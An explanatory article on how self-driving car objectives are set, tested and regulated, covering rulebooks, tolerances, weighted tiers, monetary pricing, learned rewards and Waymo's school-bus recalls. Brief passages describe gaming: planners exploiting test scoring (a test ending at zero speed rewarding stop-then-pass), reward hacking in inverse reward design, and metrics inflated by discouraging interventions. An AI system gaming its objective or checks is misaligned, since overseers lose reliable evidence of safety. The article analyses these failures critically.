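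Designers can leave two rules in a rulebook unranked, or give them equal rank and add them up. According to *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), an ordinary weighted sum amounts to giving all the rules equal rank, and a strict order to ranking every rule above or below every other.

The order can still be wrong, or right for only some situations. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car passing a stationary vehicle crossed the lane boundary to leave room when clearance ranked above lane keeping. When the two rules were swapped, it stayed in its lane and passed close to the vehicle. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance, for which progress may rank above rules such as driving on the correct side of the road. It also describes an algorithm that swaps groups of rules until the order agrees as well as possible with people's judgements of sample trajectories.

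Another nuTonomy experiment shows that a priority order can put a company's interests above safety. Two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 34 km/h, one in each lane, and the car could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. The researchers then gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that would be someone else's. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved. Censi and colleagues write that this preference for blameless collisions fully captures the concept behind RSS. RSS does, however, include a rule that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

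### When the top rule is never quite satisfied

A strict order of rules works well when several trajectories fully satisfy the top rule. On a real street, however, every trajectory carries some risk of collision, and no two risks are exactly equal. The planner therefore picks the trajectory with the lowest risk, even if the next lowest is only one in a trillion higher, and keeps the car still if that is safest. The rules about comfort, traffic law and progress never affect the choice.

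Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adds a tolerance to each rule. The planner computes

violation = max(risk − tolerance, 0)

so that all trajectories within the tolerance tie, and the next rule decides between them. Her example is a car travelling at 54 km/h towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The probabilities are invented for the example.

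| Action | Chance of hitting someone | Impact speed | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 1 in 1,000 | 54 km/h | None |
| Brake gently | 1 in 100 | 48 km/h | Slightly slower traffic |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | Discomfort and delay |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | – | Leaves the lane |

Avoiding collisions ranks first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort last, with no ranking between those two. Gentle braking is the option most likely to end in a collision because some pedestrians take it as a sign that they can cross.

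With no tolerance, the car brakes hard for every group of people on a pavement. If the designer tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the car keeps going. If the designer tolerates no collision risk but allows a metre's deviation from the lane, the car moves over. If the designer instead judges each action by its worst possible impact and tolerates impacts of up to 50 km/h, the car brakes gently, although this makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping going. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every reasonable setting.

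Tolerances need as much care as weights. A taxi that passed ten such groups a day, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone each time, would hit someone about every 100 days. A tolerance also makes the planner ignore differences in risk below it. If the tolerance is 1 in 1,000, a trajectory with a risk of 0.9 in 1,000 ties with one that has no risk, and the planner may choose the dangerous one because it is slightly more comfortable.

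### Turning priorities back into weights

Strict priorities are also slow to compute, because the planner has to solve one optimisation problem for each level in turn. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, that solves a single problem instead, typically in about 28 milliseconds on a workstation. It sorts rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and gives each tier a much larger penalty than the one below, with penalties ranging from 1 to 100 million.

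The result is again a weighted sum. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a safety violation. Even collision avoidance is enforced only through a penalty, which the planner can accept. The only hard constraints are the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration. The penalties also apply to the square of each violation, so small violations add very little. The top tier's penalty weight is 100 million times the bottom tier's, but with squaring, a violation of 0.0001 in the top tier adds the same penalty as a violation of 1 in the bottom tier, although the tiers use different units.

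In 150 simulated scenes based on Waymo's recordings, the planner relaxed its collision constraint in 2.5% of time steps and its speed-limit constraint in 1.6%. Relaxing the collision constraint means entering the safety margin around another road user, not hitting anyone. Still, the planner relaxed this top-tier constraint more often than the speed limit, which is one tier lower. Across 16 safety and legal rules, it complied about as often as the recorded human drivers, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. It did worse than they did on some rules, including speed limits (by 2.3 points) and staying off surfaces where cars can't drive (by 2.9 points).

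The planner's objective had no term for 12 of the 25 rules used to score it, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at pedestrian crossings. The planner scored well on several of these mainly because the situations they cover rarely came up. The prototype records which rules it relaxed and by how much in every planning cycle, so engineers can look for such problems afterwards.

### Pricing every outcome in money

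Priority orders avoid comparing lives with travel time, at least until someone sets a tolerance. Knox and colleagues propose making the comparison explicit. Their objective would be the expected change in net profit for everyone affected by a trip, including people outside the car. Where an outcome has no market price, designers would estimate what people would pay to get or avoid it. All the terms are then in dollars, so they can be added without weights. In 2022 Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving policy this way, though researchers had used money as the objective for stock trading and tax collection.

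A price in dollars is easy to check. Anyone can see that $1,235 is too little for a collision with a pedestrian, whereas a penalty of 222,000 on a scale of weighted seconds means little to most people. Dollar prices also make it possible to compare different companies' objectives, and a regulator could require a minimum price for a death without dictating the rest of the software.

Many people object to weighing deaths against travel time at all. If an hour of travel time is worth $20, the US Department of Transportation's figure of $11.6 million per death equals 580,000 hours, or one second saved on each of 2.1 billion trips. Someone may reasonably think that no number of saved seconds can justify killing a person. The usual reply is that every weighted sum already contains such a price, and so does every decision to let cars travel faster than walking pace. This shows that refusing to name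 a price doesn't remove it, but not that $11.6 million is the right price or that adding up tiny benefits is the right way to judge a death.

A total in dollars also leaves out who gains and who loses. The passenger saves the time while the pedestrian bears the risk, but the total is the same as if the passenger were risking his or her own life. Willingness to pay also rises with income. If the software valued a rich passenger's time at twice the usual rate and a poor pedestrian's safety at half, it would accept four times the risk to save the same second. Using one value for everyone's life and one for everyone's time removes this bias, but these values no longer measure what each person would pay.

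The value of a statistical life also comes from small changes in risk spread over many people. It is a reasonable guide to how much room to leave when passing parked cars, but a much weaker guide to whether to swerve away from two people towards one, where the person who will be hurt is already known.

In practice, the largest danger may be a company that counts only its own income and expenses. Its objective would include fares and electricity in full, but would count a cyclist's injury only as the damages the company expected to pay. If the company expected to pay $1 million for a death, its cars would take 11.6 times as much fatal risk per second saved as the Department of Transportation's figure implies.

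### Learning from recorded drivers

Designers can infer weights from human driving instead of choosing them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function under which recorded human driving scores well, and designers then use that function to train or control the car. If drivers regularly give up three seconds to leave a cyclist more room, designers can infer that those drivers value the extra room at least as much as the three seconds.

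People also speed and roll through stop signs. The method would infer that making a full stop is worth less than saving a second or two, and a car trained on that objective would also roll through. Direct imitation has the same problem.

Filtering illegal driving out of the recordings helps only with clear cases. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. A car that keeps to the limit forces most others to overtake it, and one that keeps up with traffic breaks the law, so either choice may increase the risk of a crash. The recordings show what most drivers do there but not which choice is safer.

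Scores that reward similarity to human driving can also penalise good driving. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner matched the human drivers on safety and legal rules overall, but scored 10.1 percentage points lower on two rules that measured how closely it followed the human's recorded path. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that a copy of the recording always gets full marks on such rules, however badly the human drove. On an empty two-lane road, a car that drove the same way in the other lane would lose marks for no reason related to safety.

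Knox and colleagues also point out that many methods for learning rewards learn only the weights of attributes that designers have listed, so they can't learn the importance of an attribute the designers left out. They add that there is no obvious way to check a learned reward without already knowing the correct one.

### Learning from comparisons

People can judge driving better than they drive. Lu and colleagues, mainly at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, note that a recording shows what a driver did rather than what the driver should have done. In the Waymo dataset where people rated possible trajectories, the human driver's actual path averaged 8.13, so the raters often liked another option at least as much.

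Four planners trained by imitation could not reach that score even when the researchers generated 128 plans per scene and kept the highest-rated one. Nearly all the plans were variations on one manoeuvre. When Lu and colleagues had their own planner generate eight kinds of manoeuvre, such as slowing down or changing lanes, the best of 128 plans averaged 9.14. Training on the ratings then raised the score of the single plan the planner would drive from about 7.7 to 8.21 on scenes it had not trained on. Four other planners gained between 0.04 and 0.32 from training on ratings.

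The planner's final figure of 8.21 is slightly above the human figure of 8.13, but this is weak evidence that the planner drives better than people, because its plans were never driven.

Other methods need only pairs of plans, with a label showing which is better. Yang and colleagues describe the most common one, direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy to reduce

−log σ(β × (A − R)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

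A is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the preferred plan's probability, and R is the same for the rejected plan. β controls how strongly each comparison counts. If β is 1 and training has doubled the preferred plan's probability and halved the rejected plan's, A − R is log 4 and σ is 0.8. The quantity being minimized has then fallen from 0.69 to 0.22.

The source of the labels matters more than the formula. According to Yang and colleagues, DriveDPO combines similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, so an unsafe plan can lose even if it resembles human driving. TakeAD uses moments when an expert took over from the software. VL-DPO generates the pairs with a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. This saves human effort but copies the model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues warn that the policy learns little from comparisons unless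 they involve a real trade-off, such as one between comfort and safety.

Rare dangers are especially hard to learn from raters' comparisons of clips. In the parked-van example, passing at full speed was ten times as likely to hit someone as slowing down, but the two clips would look almost the same to a rater, except that one car gets past sooner. Raters who prefer the faster clip would train the policy to accept the extra risk. Raters can correct visible faults such as rolling stops and close passes, but crash probabilities have to come from another source.

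### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward function that someone has written by hand. They treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, and as reliable only for the situations the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the central assumption, which is that the designer chose a written reward that leads to roughly the right behaviour in the training environment. By Bayes' rule,

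P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training environment) × P(true reward)

For example, suppose the designers wrote a reward that counts minutes and crashes, and trained the car on streets that were always dry. The reward gives water no cost. But because the training streets had no water, the designers would have written the same reward whether they thought driving into deep water cost nothing or $1 million, so the reward is no evidence for either figure. Even if the software gives the $1 million cost only a 1% probability, entering the water has an expected cost of $10,000, while a five-minute detour costs $1.67, so the car takes the detour.

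Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with cautious planning in new environments, and reported that the combination can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking. On real roads, though, the software can account for water only if it already has a measurement for it. A car that avoids everything missing from its training may also freeze at fallen leaves or fresh red paint on a bus lane. The designer's reward may also be wrong even for the training environment. Seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues tested ranked a crash above staying parked, so software that treated those rewards as reliable for familiar streets would infer a dangerous goal.

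### The four methods behind one cyclist

Suppose the taxi catches up with a slow cyclist on a street with a solid centre line and an empty opposite lane. It can follow for 30 seconds until the line ends, squeeze past with 0.6 metres of clearance, or cross the line and leave 1.5 metres. (All the numbers in this comparison are illustrative.)

| Option | Delay | Chance of killing the cyclist | Total cost in money |
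|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 30 s | 10 in a billion | $0.28 |
| Squeeze past | 0 s | 500 in a billion | $5.80 |
| Cross the line | 1 s | 20 in a billion | $0.24 |

The costs use $20 an hour and $11.6 million per death. The four methods lead to different choices, and a small change to the settings can reverse each one:

| Method | Choice | Change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints: 1.5 m clearance, no crossing the line | Follow | Reduce the clearance to 0.5 m, and the taxi squeezes past |
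| Strict order: collision risk, then traffic law, then progress | Follow | Tolerate 50 in a billion and rank progress above the law, and it crosses |
| Money | Cross | Charge 5 cents for crossing a solid line, and it follows |
| Imitation of drivers who mostly squeeze past | Squeeze past | Train on raters who like wide clearances, and it crosses |

Following and crossing are both defensible here, but squeezing past isn't. The methods also differ when the risk estimates fail. If the prediction software rounds all three probabilities to zero, squeezing past becomes the cheapest option in money. It also ranks first under the strict order, because it breaks no traffic rule in this example and saves the most time. The 1.5-metre constraint still blocks it, because the constraint depends on a distance the car can measure rather than a probability it has to estimate.

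This is a good reason to combine methods. A few hard limits on measurable quantities can rule out the worst actions, and penalties or priorities can rank the rest. The limits should allow an exception when every option breaks one of them, as with the fallen cyclist.

### Combinations that companies have described

Most companies that have published their designs describe a mix of hand-written and learned rules. In 2019, nuTonomy's cars used a rulebook of about 15 rules in a limited area. Engineers wrote the safety rules, which ranked highest, by hand, and the software could learn some of the lower-ranked rules from observed driving. Censi and colleagues claimed that this let a car adapt to local habits without compromising safety, even if someone tampered with the data. This claim holds only if the hand-written rules cover every danger. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in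 Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules. They also cautioned that their description might not match the company's products.

In Mobileye's 2017 design, a learned function estimates the long-term value of manoeuvres such as overtaking or following, and RSS places hard constraints on which of them the car may carry out. Autoware's separate validation stage and the pass-or-fail tests in PDMS serve a similar purpose. Torc's prototype combines hard physical limits with weighted tiers, but Torc says the prototype does not represent any production system.

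Researchers at both Mobileye and nuTonomy wanted public authorities to make the most important choices, which were the braking and response-time assumptions in RSS for Mobileye and the highest-ranked rules on safety and liability for nuTonomy. Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy wrote that engineers should not settle such questions. They proposed national or global rules, set after a public debate, that would leave the lower priorities to each manufacturer.

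## How a wrong objective is found before and after release

Engineers can't tell from the software's own score that its objective is wrong, however they wrote it. To find the mistake, someone has to measure the driving another way, first in tests and then on the road.

### Tests on measures the software was not trained on

Engineers normally test a planner on scenes kept out of training, to check that it has not just memorised the training scenes. New scenes don't expose a wrong objective if the same formula scores them. PDMS, for example, would not penalise driving on the wrong side of the road, however many new scenes a team added.

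To find a wrong objective, a team has to test the car on a measure it was not trained on. A team that trains on progress, comfort and collisions could measure how much room the car leaves for cyclists, or how often experienced drivers watching a recording would have braked sooner. Closed-loop tests provided a separate measure for the Toyota planner, whose collisions rose while its training score improved.

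Even a separate measure becomes less reliable if a team keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a planner that are equally safe, and chance moves each test result by about 4 percentage points. The best result will be about 7.5 points above average through luck alone. If the team keeps that version, makes 20 more from it and repeats the test, it is gradually training the planner on the test. Someone outside the team should therefore keep a few tests hidden from the team until the release decision.

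Engineers take test scenarios from crash reports, traffic law and near misses in their own recordings, and vary the details. For a stopped school bus, they might vary the car's direction of approach (three options), the width of the road (two), the model of bus (seven), the state of its lights and stop arm (three), whether children are visible, and whether other drivers wait or pass illegally. These variations make 504 combinations, and adding rain or darkness would make more.

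How often each scenario should appear depends on the purpose of the test. To estimate how often a fleet will crash, engineers need scenarios in roughly the proportions of real traffic, where stopped school buses are rare. To find faults, they need far more stopped school buses than a car would normally meet.

Test designers also have to choose when the test ends. If a school-bus test ends as soon as the car's speed reaches zero, a car that stops, waits three seconds and drives past the bus will get full marks.

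### What a safety case has to argue

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what the argument should cover but doesn't prescribe a minimum score. The company supports each claim with evidence, and an independent assessor looks for gaps.

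A safety case could describe the sensors, brakes and testing at length and still take the objective for granted. To cover the objective, the company would need to argue that:

- every known hazard has a term in the objective, or another part of the software that deals with it
- the weights or priorities imply trade-offs that the company would defend in public
- the evidence of safety comes from measures that the software was not trained to improve
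- the company has decided in advance which results on the road would prove the argument wrong

UL 4600 calls measures of the last kind *safety performance indicators*. One could be the share of school bus encounters in which a car moves off while the bus's stop arm is out. If that share rose above a set limit, the company would stop driving near schools.

Waymo published twelve criteria in 2025 for approving a software release. They include predicted collision risk, compliance with the rules of the road, and impeded progress, meaning cars that get stuck or hold up traffic. Each is sensible, but a list of criteria doesn't determine which should take priority when two conflict, as compliance and progress can behind a stopped school bus.

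### Miles per disengagement

While a company is still testing with safety drivers, the best-known public figure is miles per disengagement. Under California's rules, a disengagement counted only if the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

Miles per disengagement doesn't account for how difficult the driving was. Suppose a car averages one disengagement per 50,000 miles on freeways and one per 5,000 miles downtown. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the next example.) If the company splits 100,000 miles equally between the two, it reports 11 disengagements, or about 9,100 miles per disengagement. If it shifts to 90% freeway driving with the same software, the figure nearly triples to about 26,000.

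The disengagement count doesn't reflect severity either. It goes up by one whether the driver grabs the wheel to save a pedestrian or takes over because the car has stopped in an awkward place.

The easiest way to raise miles per disengagement is to tell safety drivers to intervene less. Suppose drivers intervene 100 times over 100,000 miles, and five of those interventions prevent a crash. If their managers then ask them to wait until they are sure they need to step in, they might intervene only 40 times over the same distance and prevent three of the five crashes. Miles per disengagement would rise from 1,000 to 2,500, but there would be two more crashes.

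A company can get better information from the same interventions by simulating what would have happened without them. In 2020 Waymo published such an analysis of 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area. Its cars had made contact with something 18 times, and the simulations showed another 29 contacts if the safety drivers had not stepped in. The second figure depends on assumptions about how other people would have reacted, but it is at least a count of the events that matter. Discouraging interventions would turn some of the simulated contacts into real ones, so it would not lower the total.

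### Crash rates against human drivers

Once cars run without a safety driver, companies compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo's researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, than the researchers would have expected of human drivers on similar roads. Waymo has since claimed a 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives the same figure and adds that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes per mile in four cities, according to Digital Trends'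 *Waymo's driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin*.

Human drivers don't report every scrape to the police, while robotaxi companies have to report even minor contacts, so researchers comparing the two must either adjust the human figures or compare only crashes serious enough for both sides to record. They also have to match the cities and types of road. Differences as large as Waymo's are unlikely to come from these adjustments alone.

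But a good average provides almost no evidence about rare situations. *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, from FOX 7 Austin, reports NHTSA's count of 36 children struck and killed by other vehicles near school buses from 2014 to 2023. Americans drove roughly 32 trillion miles in that decade, or about 900 billion miles per death. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in 2025. At that mileage, a fleet as dangerous around school buses as human drivers would average one such death about every 8,500 years. A fleet 100 times as dangerous would average one every 85 years. Even the more dangerous fleet could have an excellent overall crash rate, and nobody would find its fault by counting deaths.

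People can find a wrong objective by counting the mistakes it causes. Digital Trends gives a mild example from Austin, Texas, where Waymo's cars had collected 83 parking tickets and $9,325 in fines since 2024. Of these tickets, 64 were for tow-away zones. Cars running the same program tend to repeat the same mistake, while human drivers make different ones. The fines averaged about $112, so the company could afford to leave the fault alone, though a fault that made cars illegally pass school buses would be more serious.

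### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street to the right of such a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes this route. The agency thought it highly likely that there had been similar incidents.

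The Austin school district has cameras on its buses. A contractor reviews the footage, and district police mail a citation to the owner of any vehicle they judge to have passed a bus illegally. By 20 November, the district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars. In one, according to the district's letter to Waymo, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's schools knew of six more cases.

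Waymo's engineers found a cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. On 20 November, the district's lawyers wrote that five violations had occurred since Waymo announced the update on the 5th, though some of those cars may not have received it yet. They demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused to stop (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

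In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall changed nothing on the road because every car had received the fix three weeks earlier.

FOX 7 Austin listed four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. Video from 19 December appears to show a Waymo slowing but not fully stopping as an adult and a child cross in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

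NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the January incident. An empty Waymo was coming towards a school bus on a road with two lanes each way. It was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, but the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus. Four human drivers had already passed the bus while the Waymo waited, and another followed the Waymo. Nobody was hurt. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

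On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall worked, and NHTSA opened this one because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March.

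Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, which makes it hard to interpret the claim that most came after the fix. The software release that Waymo blamed dates from 20 August 2025, about 13 weeks before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If 20 incidents happened in those 13 weeks and the fix then halved the weekly rate, another 23 would follow in the next 30 weeks of school, so most incidents would still have come after the fix.

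Waymo's reply makes that explanation less likely. If the incidents stopped in March, most of them must have happened within about 19 weeks, several of which were holidays. The weekly rate would then have barely dropped, unless the cars were meeting many more buses than before. But an incident can go uncited, because a citation requires a camera on the bus and a police force that acts on the footage, and many districts may have neither.

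Comparisons with human drivers don't settle how bad Waymo's record is. Waymo received 24 of the more than 7,000 citations Austin's district issued over the period, or about 0.3%. If its cars made up less than 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped buses, they did worse than average. The district also told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people who got one citation did not get a second. Holding Waymo to that figure is a little unfair, since one person meets far fewer buses than a fleet does, but the figure shows that the district expected drivers to learn from a citation.

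### Was the objective at fault?

Waymo explained the original fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features to stop the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. These features predated the August release, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on.

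Ng's method of correcting one component at a time suggests that the fault was in prediction. If engineers had told the planner that the bus would stay where it was, the car would presumably have waited. But according to the filing, the fix also changed the software's priorities, so that it no longer puts getting out of another vehicle's way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Under the old priorities, even a car that really was in the bus's way would have broken the law by driving past the stop arm.

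A penalty that is too low can go unnoticed until another component changes. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 3 points for passing a stopped school bus and 5 for holding up a priority vehicle. If it estimates a 10% chance of being in the priority vehicle's way, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.5, so the car waits. If a new prediction model raises that estimate to 80%, the expected penalty for waiting becomes 4, so the car passes the bus. The penalty of 3 was always too low, but no test with the old predictions would have revealed it. Engineers who change one component therefore need to repeat the tests of rules they haven't touched.

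Engineers had a reason to let one traffic rule override another. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get past. The same readiness to keep moving is dangerous next to a bus that is letting children off.

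Waymo linked only 12 citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Austin alone had documented 19 passes by 20 November. Some of these passes either didn't lead to a citation or had another cause.

For the passes after the fix, the public evidence points in several directions:

- **Perception.** Waymo and the district collected data on buses' light patterns in different conditions, which would make sense if the software sometimes failed to recognise the signals.
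- **The rule itself.** The district's transport director said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. A rule that is satisfied once the car has stopped would produce that behaviour, but so would losing sight of the lights after stopping.
- **Remote assistance.** On 12 January the car stopped and asked the right question, and a person gave the wrong answer.

In the January case, Waymo had also chosen to let the car proceed on a single answer from an assistant. Suppose, for illustration, that driving past a bus with active signals has a 1 in a million chance of killing a child, and that waiting delays a passenger by 30 seconds. At $11.6 million per death and $20 per hour of delay, the car should go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 1.4%. If an assistant is wrong more often than that about a bus with its lights on, the assistant's answer alone isn't a good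 enough check. This car had no passenger to delay, so waiting for a second opinion would have cost even less.

To complete Ng's test, investigators would need the software's scores for staying and going in each incident, recalculated with the true state of the bus. Waymo has not published these scores. The public record is therefore evidence that a wrong priority was part of the original fault, but it doesn't establish what caused the later passes.

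### What regulators can demand

US law doesn't require federal approval before a company puts a new driving system on the road. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the federal standards, which contain no test of how software drives. If NHTSA finds a defect after release that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, it can order a recall, though companies usually file one before NHTSA orders it.

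Recalls deal mainly with how the car behaves. In the flooded-road recall, the defect was that the car "may slow but not stop" on detecting deep water (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The June recall over freeway construction describes cars that may enter a closed zone and continue at speed. Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect empty in both the flooding and the school-bus filings, although it explained the school-bus fault under another heading. On 19 November 2026 the company filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes, for which it had no finished remedy, and one over intersections where a person directs the traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A company can go through many such recalls, fixing one situation at a time, without anyone outside checking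 the priorities that the situations have in common.

NHTSA can also demand detailed information about how a company's cars make decisions. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo when its software or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped school bus. For each incident, it requested an explanation of the decision and video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions of other people's movements. It also asked for the measures and criteria Waymo uses to judge safety, every relevant design change since March 2020, and the number of stopped school buses each car had met, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. A company that doesn't answer can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

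NHTSA has also begun to ask about the objective, or what a car was meant to do. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the agency said it expected to examine the system's "intended behavior" near schools, including whether it kept to the speed limit. The public may see little of what the agency finds.

Britain has chosen to approve vehicles in advance, and in 2025 the government said it planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving. Pointing out that five human drivers passed the same bus in Austin would also help a company little,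 since none of them was driving carefully and competently.

The British standard still describes how safe the driving should be and leaves the company to decide what its software optimises. The Act makes it an offence for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, so officials can expect a truthful answer about weights and priorities if they know to ask.

UN rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, are more specific. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. A car must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When another vehicle cuts in, one way to decide whether a collision is preventable is to compare the car with a model of a competent driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, then brakes at up to about 7.6 m/s². If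 the model driver would have avoided the crash, the car must avoid it too. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving, which would require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring after release.

All of these rules set requirements for behaviour. A safety case or an information request can reveal the objective, but only if the assessor asks for it. NHTSA came close when it asked Waymo for the path that each car planned and the predictions behind it. If the agency also asked for the scores of that path and of staying put, its investigators could run Ng's comparison themselves. A car driven by a single trained network may have no such scores. Investigators would then have to run the network through hundreds of simulated school-bus stops and watch what it does.
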